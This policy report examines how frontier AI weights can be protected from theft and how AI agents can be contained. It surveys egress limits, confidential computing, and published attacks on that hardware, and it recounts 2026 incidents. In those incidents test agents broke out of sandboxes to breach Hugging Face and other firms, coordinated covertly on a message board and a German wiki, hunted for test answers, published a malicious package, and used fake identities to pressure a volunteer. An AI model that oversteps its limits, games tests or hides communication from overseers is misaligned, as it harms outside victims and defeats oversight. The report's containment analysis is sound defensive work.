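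Exceptions would be the hardest part to write. Developers sometimes have good reasons to move a whole weights file, for example to a new data centre, and a thief could try to disguise a theft as such a transfer. Anthropic said one of its next steps was to reduce exceptions to its security controls. A law could require that two people approve each large transfer and that the developer keep a record of it for the auditor.

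The rule would be easiest to follow before release, when the developer has no outside customers for the model and little reason to send out much data. After release, a fixed cap would become harder to meet as the service grew, because twice as many customers need roughly twice as much text. A developer could respond by compressing the model's answers or checking them more closely, but small competitors might find both difficult.

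### Where a limit fails

An egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with a portable drive. Greenblatt therefore also proposed a building with a single entrance, thorough searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. This would be expensive, though perhaps manageable if people rarely needed to go in.

A cap on outbound data also offers limited protection against insiders with the right permissions. An engineer who can approve a large transfer or change the cap does not need to hide weights in the answers sent to customers. The people who manage the cap therefore need as much supervision as those with access to the weights.

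A cap on outbound data gives small models little protection because their files are small. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at half a byte each takes up 15 GB, which a thief could copy in a day and a half under a cap of 10 GB a day. If the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft would take less than half a day. Developers often build smaller models to serve a lot of traffic cheaply, which makes a tight cap even harder to set.

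Heavy traffic is the most serious problem for upload limits at large commercial services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB of uncompressed text, so in two days OpenAI sent out more data than a trillion-parameter model contains. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calculated how long it would take to steal a 0.64-terabyte model if each user session leaked 128 bytes. The theft would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months at a billion. Someone who replied conceded that the method assumes the total outflow is similar in size to the weights, but considered this reasonably likely for a developer's most capable model.

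Pictures, sound and video make the problem much worse. If each customer in the scenario modelled by Brown and colleagues also received half an hour of voice and half an hour of video a day, a thief could take the whole uncompressed model in under four hours. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished media to customers, so that a tight cap can apply to the language model's servers. This would not work for a single model that produces the video itself.

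An intruder who controls the servers can also use the model there without copying the weights. Greenblatt thought this would probably be much less bad than a full theft but could still cause huge problems. An egress limit would restrict how many answers the intruder could take out, but a few pages of instructions for a cyberattack would easily fit under any practical cap.

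## Protecting weights on hardware the developer does not own

A developer can measure outgoing data and search staff only in buildings it controls, but many copies of frontier weights are kept elsewhere. Most developers own too few chips to serve all their customers, so they rent machines from cloud companies or let those companies sell access to the model. Some customers, such as banks, do not want their data to leave their own data centres, so the model has to run there. Governments want models on networks with no internet connection. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Outside testers usually work through an API, but some tests are easier with direct access to the weights, such as checking whether retraining removes a model's safeguards.

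The table gives typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Where the copy is | Who usually holds the keys | Who can read an ordinary machine's memory | Whom the law binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The developer, often through a key service that the host runs | The host's administrators | The developer; in the EU, also the host under general security law |
| Customer's data centre | The customer, unless the developer insists on keeping them | The customer's administrators | The developer; the customer only under the rules of its own industry |
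| Government network | The agency | The agency's administrators and contractors | The developer; the agency under government security rules |
| Tester's machines | The tester | The tester's administrators and any cloud company it uses | The developer; the tester mostly by contract |

Holding the encryption keys gives a developer only limited control over weights on someone else's hardware. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them into its memory to run the model, and whoever administers the computer can read that memory.

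### How the duty reaches a host

The American frontier laws and the EU's AI Act bind the developer but not its hosts. In California, a developer that promises in its framework to give weights only to partners with equivalent security breaks the law if it gives them to a partner with weaker security.

The developer then passes its duty on through a contract, which can require the host to vet its staff, limit access, report intrusions and admit auditors. The contract also has to bind the host's suppliers. Fireworks AI's second intruder, for example, came in through an outside company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. But a regulator generally cannot enforce a private contract, and commercial contracts usually cap damages far below the harm a stolen model could do. The developer may also have little leverage to demand strict terms. Amazon and Google, for example, both host Anthropic's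 models, supply the company with chips and own part of it.

General security law can bind a host directly. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers most medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their systems and the data on them, which would include a customer's model weights. They must also consider how much an incident would harm society and the economy, so a regulator could expect more of a company that stores frontier weights than of one that stores less sensitive data. Like the AI Act, however, NIS2 doesn't define a sufficient level of protection for weights. It also excludes government bodies that work on defence or national security.

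The United States has no equivalent law for cloud companies in general. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses organisations that run AI systems as well as those that build them, but it is voluntary. The government intends it to be the basis of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

### Unlocking the weights on someone else's machine

Confidential computing is meant to let a host run a model without being able to read it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design for running a proprietary model on another company's machines.

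1. The developer encrypts the weights and packages the software that will run them. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the developer also signs the weights, so that anyone can detect tampering.
2. The host starts the package on a machine with suitable chips. The processor runs it as a confidential virtual machine, a computer within the computer, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's own software never receives. It also records a fingerprint of the software as it starts.
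3. The processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report, which is called remote attestation. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a technical paper on this kind of system, the processor's report contains the fingerprint, and the AI chip's report lets the recipient verify that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in protected mode. The AI chip's report also includes a one-time number, so the host cannot reuse an old report.
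4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the software and settings with what the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, a key-release service sends the decryption key into the confidential virtual machine. If anything does not match, it withholds the key, and the host is left with a file it cannot use.
6. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the AI chip over an encrypted link.

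A host that ran the services in steps 4 and 5 would be checking itself. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian developer, describes the company's protected service, which relies on a separate service run by Intel for verification. The developer should also control the key release or give that control to someone independent of the host. This is difficult on a government network with no outside connection, because the verification service and the keys would have to be inside it and the developer would have to trust the agency.

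Even when every step works, attestation confirms which software started, not whether that software has a flaw that could let an intruder in. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists such flaws among the dangers the design does not address, along with a dishonest or hacked key-release administrator, physical attack, and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use). The host can also switch the machine off at any time.

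Published sources disagree about whether the weights are still encrypted once they reach the AI chip's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the memory of NVIDIA's H100 chip as unprotected and says its successor, the B100, adds encryption. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the newer generation also only controls access to that memory, leaving the weights in it readable to anyone who can get at the hardware. Before putting weights on hardware it does not own, a developer should get a written answer from NVIDIA about whether the chip's memory is encrypted.

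Jain and colleagues believe that most models still run without confidential computing. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security. Gekker and colleagues describe joint projects by Microsoft and OpenAI and by Amazon and Anthropic to bring it into everyday use, but they also report a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services, and no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips.

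### What confidential computing costs

Slower performance is becoming a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, a large model served on four or eight chips produced about 1 to 3% less output with the protection on. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%.

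The protection hardly slows the calculations. The delay comes from encrypting data sent between chips, including the processor's commands to the AI chip, which each took about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 separate commands per step ran 2.4 times slower with the protection on, but only 4% slower when the researchers bundled the commands.

Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests an interest in the result, and they measured speed without testing the security. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports a low performance penalty, under 7% for a small model and almost nothing for a larger one. The low figures depend on the kind of work, however. Asad and Grunseid found high penalties when a model read long texts and wrote short answers, as it might when a bank submits whole contracts and asks for one-line assessments.

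For most services, confidential computing now looks like the tugboats' radios, a cheap precaution that much of the industry has not yet adopted. The EU Code requires it only "as appropriate", but a developer would struggle to justify not using it for weights on a customer's premises.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that confidential computing relies on. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, while others require only an administrator's control of its software. Chip makers have responded very differently to the two kinds.

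In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access and control of the operating system could read traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. An earlier estimate put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a secret attestation-signing key from an Intel machine that passed every official check. They could then forge attestation reports for machines with no protection, and pass NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a different computer. A dishonest host could use the same method to obtain a developer's decryption key and read the weights. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

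Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks on the memory bus as outside what their products are meant to stop. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, and Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, AMD offers updates against another attack requiring physical access that it also considered out of scope.

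Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors, needs no physical access. A host with administrative control can misdirect some of the processor's memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and gave the host full access to supposedly protected memory. *Fabricked* (2026), the researchers' paper, describes forging attestation reports and running a customer's protected machine in a debugging mode without detection. The researchers told AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December and published its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), in April. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and recorded no direct loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account.

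For a few months, a host that knew of the flaw could have defeated the protection. A machine without the update is still vulnerable. AMD's advisory gives the minimum firmware version that customers should require in an attestation report. A developer whose key-release service doesn't check the version gets little benefit from the fix.

Sharing chips with other customers adds another risk. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers ran a program on the same AI chip as someone else's model and read the model's weights from the chip's memory. They used the weights only to identify the model's family, but the experiment is a good reason to require that no other customer share the chips.

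Confidential computing is still well worth having, because an attacker must find a new flaw or open the machine rather than just type an administrator's command. But given the makers' position on physical attacks, somebody must also guard the building, and on rented or customer-owned hardware that will be the party the developer is trying not to rely on. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places, or at least verifying where a machine is.

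### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, a software defence built by Jain and colleagues, is designed to protect a model if a thief gets a raw copy of an AI chip's memory or of the data travelling to it. Standard software stores a model's layers in order and in large unbroken blocks, so a thief can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them around the memory in small pages, and fills the connection's spare capacity with meaningless traffic. The model still runs normally because the software keeps a private index of where everything is.

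The researchers tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also emulated an attack on the connection to a small image classifier in software, because the real attack needs special hardware. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

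CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. Rearranging the memory takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, and an operator can do it once at the start or repeat it occasionally. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. That delay is small compared with the effect of an egress limit, which can stretch a theft to months.

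The results show that CloakLM defeats thieves who expect the model to be stored in order in memory, but not that it would defeat one who knows about CloakLM and has more than eight hours. That thief would still have every piece of the model and might be able to recognise the pieces. *GPUBreach* identified model families from simple statistics of their layers, and Brown and colleagues could undo much of a different kind of rearrangement. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder.

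CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy operating system and administrator. It could help protect the weights from another tenant or a technician who taps a cable, but an administrator could read the private index. It therefore suits a machine that the developer runs in someone else's building better than one the customer runs. A developer could use it alongside confidential computing, but not as a replacement if the developer distrusts the host.

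### A sealed box for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe how the tamper-resistant box that RAND recommended, which they call a secure weight module, might work. It would do all the model's calculations itself, with no operating system and no command that could copy the weights out. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, separate from the memory used for questions and answers. A second circuit would watch for forbidden operations, and sensors would erase the device's secrets if someone tried to open it.

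Such a module would remove much of what attackers exploit today. Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one of them can expose the weights. The module would be simpler, so it would be easier to check and perhaps to verify mathematically. It would also resist physical attack, so it would suit the places where confidential computing is weakest, such as a customer's server room.

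Nobody has built a sealed module that can protect a frontier model's weights. Banks and governments already use sealed modules for encryption keys, but those do simple work, while a module for weights would need the processing power of a full AI chip. The firms that Gekker and colleagues cite estimate that developing protection against state-level tampering would take 18 months to four years, and the complete device is probably several years away. The design goal is to slow a model by less than 10%.

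The device would need secure updates that don't give attackers a new way in, and someone would have to hold the keys that authorise those updates. In current confidential computing, the hardware maker controls the keys by default, which governments may not accept. The model's outputs would still leave the device, so a customer could use them to train another model (distillation). Once such devices exist, a law could require them for the most dangerous models.

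### A model on a bank's own servers

Suppose a developer licenses a one-terabyte model to a bank in Frankfurt for use on confidential client files in the bank's own data centre. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of one NVIDIA B200 chip as 183 GB, so a server with eight of them can hold the whole model. The developer would then be putting everything a thief would need into one machine that the bank's staff can physically access.

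The AI Act binds the developer. The bank is normally only a user of the model, although it could become a provider if it retrained the model heavily. The bank must follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets security rules for financial firms in place of the main NIS2 duties. Those rules protect the bank's systems and the data on them, but the bank's regulator focuses mainly on the bank's stability and its clients, and may never examine who could steal the model.

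Before delivery, the two companies should agree on:

- which servers may run the model, identified by their individual processors, and where they will stand
- who may enter the room, with two people present and a camera recording whenever anyone opens a server
- who runs the verification and key-release services, and that changing their rules takes two people
- how quickly the bank must install security updates, and that the service releases no keys to a server that is behind
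- a cap on the data leaving the server, and who reads the meter
- background checks for the bank's administrators and its maintenance contractors
- audits by the developer, and how soon the bank must report a suspected intrusion
- what happens to the keys and the encrypted files when the contract ends.

The developer's software will have access to the bank's clients' files, so the bank will also have demands. It should be able to inspect that software and use the attestation to confirm that the server runs the version it inspected. Red Hat also argues that attestation has to work in both directions.

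The hardest term to settle is what happens when a check fails. The developer wants the key withheld at once, but financial regulators don't want an important banking service to stop because a supplier's computer rejected an update. A grace period would let the model run on a machine that may have been tampered with. A better arrangement would be for the bank to keep a less capable model on standby, one whose theft would matter little.

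The developer should test the arrangement with a dummy file before sending the real weights. The key-release service should refuse any server that has old firmware, is in debugging mode, or is not on the list. A tester with the bank's highest administrative rights should try to read the dummy file from memory and send it out of the building. Someone from the developer should also visit the room to check that the door locks, since an attestation report does not show this.

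With these measures in place, an ordinary bank administrator probably could not steal the weights. An employee with the right skills, cheap equipment and a few unobserved hours with the server still might, and so might an intruder who finds a flaw in the software that runs the model. If a new attack on the processor became public, the developer could withhold the key the next time the server started, but that would not recover any copy already made. The bank could also train its own model on the answers it receives, and the developer would see little of what the bank was doing because the bank's client files are confidential.

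Whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the EU Code depends on the attackers named in the developer's Security Goal. If the goal covers only criminals and insiders, the arrangement might well meet it. If it also covers foreign intelligence services, the developer would have to show that the bank can keep their agents from physically reaching the server, because the processor makers do not claim that their chips can withstand an attacker who opens the case. For its most dangerous model, the developer would be safer keeping the weights and offering the bank an API.

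## Keeping AI systems off computers whose owners have not agreed

An AI agent can do damage on someone else's computer without its weights being copied there, because a program called a harness turns the model's output into commands and sends them out. During 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems this way, and there is no sign that anyone at either company wanted them to. Laws on securing weights don't obviously cover this, because no weights moved.

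### Acting, running and copying

The word "escape" can describe three different events, which differ mainly in how much the developer can still do afterwards.

| Event | What the outside computer runs | What the developer can still do | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on it remotely | Only the commands it receives | Stop the model | Several in 2026 |
| An agent's program runs on it | Software that the agent wrote or installed | Stop the model, though the owner has to remove the software | Hugging Face's servers; 15 systems that ran a package written by Claude |
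| It receives the weights | The model itself, if it has enough chips | Very little | None in public; tests have shown parts of the process |

An agent can leave a simple tool on an outside computer, and that tool may keep working after the developer stops the model. The agent could also leave a copy of its harness. That copy could direct an agent from the outside computer, but it would have to send requests to the model, and the developer could refuse them. None of the first-hand accounts of the 2026 incidents describes an agent installing its harness elsewhere.

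### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could break into software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research prototype it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet connection but could fetch software from an internal store that could connect to the outside world. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to reach the internet.

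On 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the company's dataset workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. They also installed a small program that collected instructions and sent back results, so the incident included both the first and second events in the table.

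The report doesn't describe any weights leaving OpenAI. The largest file whose size it gives is 731 megabytes, and that file moved from an outside service into OpenAI's test environment. A one-terabyte model would be nearly 1,400 times as large.

Axios reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software store. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

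Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's account.

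OpenAI's report describes agents looking for the answers to their test, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were trying to pass, often on a task they could not complete honestly. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

### Anthropic's three cases and the British tests

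OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

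In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans such packages. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

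Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. This is partly fair, since Claude had false information about where it was. But in all four runs of the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three cases.

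The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access to measure what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

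Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, a rate of one in 35. These rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and an error in the instructions for some runs made success within the rules appear impossible to the agent.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its systems.

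### Later cases

AISI's announcement was one of two on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI stressed that these outside tests used versions of its models with reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use.

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki as a message board since May. Their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 15,000 edits and says agents kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) says OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks.

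The same month, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). An OpenAI agent also got past the controls on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, though nobody found patient records among them (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists, among other incidents, agents that changed an outside party's database.

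Most of these agents were in training or testing. At those stages, developers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, and outsiders can see the least of what happens.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI has also tested whether models can copy themselves. The models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The tests build on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that AISI published in April 2025. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying weights out, setting up on new machines and staying there. Given ten attempts, the best model AISI tested at that time had a more than 50% chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

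The 60% success rate comes from tests of separate steps, but a real replication needs every step to work in sequence. If there were four independent steps and each worked 60% of the time, the whole chain would work about 13% of the time. Models could copy weights only where security was simple, and they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. They were also following instructions, so the tests measure ability, not whether a model would try to replicate unprompted.

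In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters had started separate running copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. But the models' weights were already on the machine where the agents worked. An unreleased frontier model would first have to get access to weights that its developer is trying to guard.

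The 2026 incidents were not set up as replication tests, but they give newer evidence on some of these steps. Identity checks slowed Claude down when it tried to publish its package, because it needed an email account and most providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a provider that did not require one. At OpenAI, agents in a later test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

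The hardest steps, obtaining a frontier model's weights and finding chips to run them, have not been tested in real conditions. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the weights were presumably out of reach. The Hugging Face worker machines processed datasets and probably lacked the AI chips that a frontier model needs.

### When nobody meant it to happen

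No American or European law clearly makes it an offence for an AI agent to end up on someone else's computer when nobody intended it. EU law comes closest to holding the developer responsible.

California's SB 53, which the New York and Illinois laws follow closely, requires a framework to address dangers including a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This counts as a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The same threshold applies to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

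Nothing made public suggests that the Hugging Face breach came near those figures. Even if an incident did, the developer would break the framework duty only if it failed to do what its framework promised. In July, OpenAI would have broken a promise that "high-risk tests run without any route to the internet", but it would probably have kept a promise to "take steps to isolate high-risk tests".

"Loss of control" is one of four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess. The Code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication among the possible sources. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code and Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks, apply regardless of intent, so the Commission could find a developer's containment inadequate even if the failure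 was unintentional.

The Commission would face two difficulties with the Hugging Face case. First, OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing, so it could argue that it had not lost control of the agents, only lost track of them. The Commission might do better to rely on cyber offence, another of the Code's four risks. Second, it is unsettled whether the Act covers models under test. The research prototype, which did most of the damage, is harder to bring under the Act than GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI never meant to put it on the market.

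Computer-misuse laws, the obvious criminal laws to apply here, were written for human intruders. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers damage that the intruder did not intend, but the access must be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional unauthorised access.

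OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test targets, and nothing in the published accounts suggests the staff meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Someone can commit an offence without malice, for example by breaking into a computer out of curiosity, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone meant the agents to get into Hugging Face's systems, or knew they were getting in and let them continue.

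A company that restarts a test after a first incident, without fixing a fault it knows about, can hardly claim to be surprised when agents get out again. But ignoring a risk is normally recklessness, and the basic access offences require more than recklessness. American courts hold companies responsible for crimes their employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not an employee, and no court appears to have treated an AI agent's aims as its developer's intent.

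The law is easier to apply when a person puts an agent where it should not be. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a WIRED investigation from October, which alleges that a contractor ran a personal Claude agent in a Pentagon computing environment for about two months and that the agent apparently sent credentials to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the allegations were true, investigators could at least ask what the contractor knew and had permission to do.

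### Controls that keep an agent in

The most basic control is a network with no route out. "No internet access" is too weak a description of this control, because in OpenAI's tests in July, agents with no direct access could still reach a service that had it. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from indirect access too. It also puts one set of limits around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face a barrier it cannot reconfigure.

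Some work needs an outside connection, for instance to download tools. An allow-list permits traffic only to approved destinations, but agents can still use any approved site that accepts posts to send data out or communicate with each other. The German wiki shows that a rule allowing agents to read but not write needs testing on real websites. Anthropic concluded that someone should have checked every path to the internet before its tests began.

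Credentials need limits as well. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to its software store, which helped them find one another, and some of the access tokens they later obtained were valid for a year. It is safer to give each agent its own credential that permits only one task and expires within minutes or hours. A stolen credential then soon stops working, and the log records which agent used it. The same practice would protect possible victims, since the agents got into Hugging Face partly with users' keys that were exposed on the public internet.

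Clear instructions also help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were off limits. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside infrastructure over 100 times less often with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. Instructions are easy to add, but they work only if the model follows them, and AISI thinks good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds.

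Monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers miss. AISI noticed what its agents were doing only because general security software flagged unusual traffic. It is now building monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block an action. OpenAI uses AI models to read an agent's commands and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The company claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

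An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. The person who received OpenAI's alert of 27 June looked into it and let the test continue, whereas AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is the right approach, because a mistaken pause loses a few hours of computing. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

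After an AI agent is stopped, the victim's computers still need to be cleaned up. The owner needs to know which machines the agent reached, what it copied, what it left running and which credentials to replace. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic told those two on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents, and was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

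Public disclosure is usually much slower. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Part of that delay comes from late discovery. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it did not look for them until July. A rule that required notice within a few days of discovery would therefore help only if developers also had to check their records.

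### Proposals for a duty to contain

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face incident by calling for containment language in the FRONTIER Act. On 24 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The 2026 incidents support this argument, because a law that applied only from release would not have covered the research prototype.

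The simplest rule would require developers to isolate any test or training run that uses a highly capable model with its safeguards reduced. AISI has adopted a similar rule. Its staff must now justify internet access, which its hacking tests previously had by default.

AISI originally allowed internet access during tests because real attackers have it, and this is also the best objection to a ban. A model that looks harmless in isolation might be dangerous with a search engine and a few downloaded tools. If isolation made tests less realistic, developers could underestimate a model's abilities and release it. This is a good reason to allow exceptions, but hardly justifies leaving the connection open throughout. Testers can copy many of the tools they need onto the isolated network beforehand, and a named person could approve live access for the rest while someone watches.

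A badly drafted rule might also achieve nothing. OpenAI could have complied in July with a law banning "direct internet access" for hacking tests. An effective rule would have to cover indirect routes through shared services and require developers to test their own barriers regularly by attacking them. It would also have to bind outside testers, because two of the main incidents happened in environments that Irregular and AISI had set up.

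Another worry is that punishment would discourage honesty. A law that fined a company for every escape would give it a reason not to look for them. Anthropic searched its 141,006 runs voluntarily, and two of the victims would probably never have found out otherwise. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again.

Legislators could treat a developer's failure to isolate a dangerous test separately from an agent's escape. A developer that ran such a test on an open network would be in breach whether or not an agent got out. A developer that isolated the test properly, stopped it promptly and told the affected owner would not be in breach, even if an agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. This rule would not require proof of intent, and an auditor could check compliance before any outside computer was affected.

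## Watching for misuse and for stolen copies

A developer can stop or report only what it notices. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to notice its models' first break-ins of 2026. To meet its duties, a developer needs to know who reads the weights and what customers do with the model. Watching customers raises harder legal questions than watching access to the weights, because customers are outsiders with privacy rights and contracts of their own.

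### Who has read the weights

The best place for a log is the service that releases decryption keys, because nobody can use an encrypted weights file without a key. Each entry should record who or what requested the key, from which machine, for which model and for what approved task. The developer also has to log what each machine copies afterwards, since a thief may take the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them.

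A server loads the whole file each time it starts, so an alert on every read would be useless. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and restarts each one weekly, the log will show more than 140 legitimate full reads a day. A better method is to compare each read with the planned work and raise an alert if a server requests a key when it isn't due to start. This works less well against an intruder with valid credentials and a plausible task. Fireworks AI's first intruder, for example, used the company's internal credentials.

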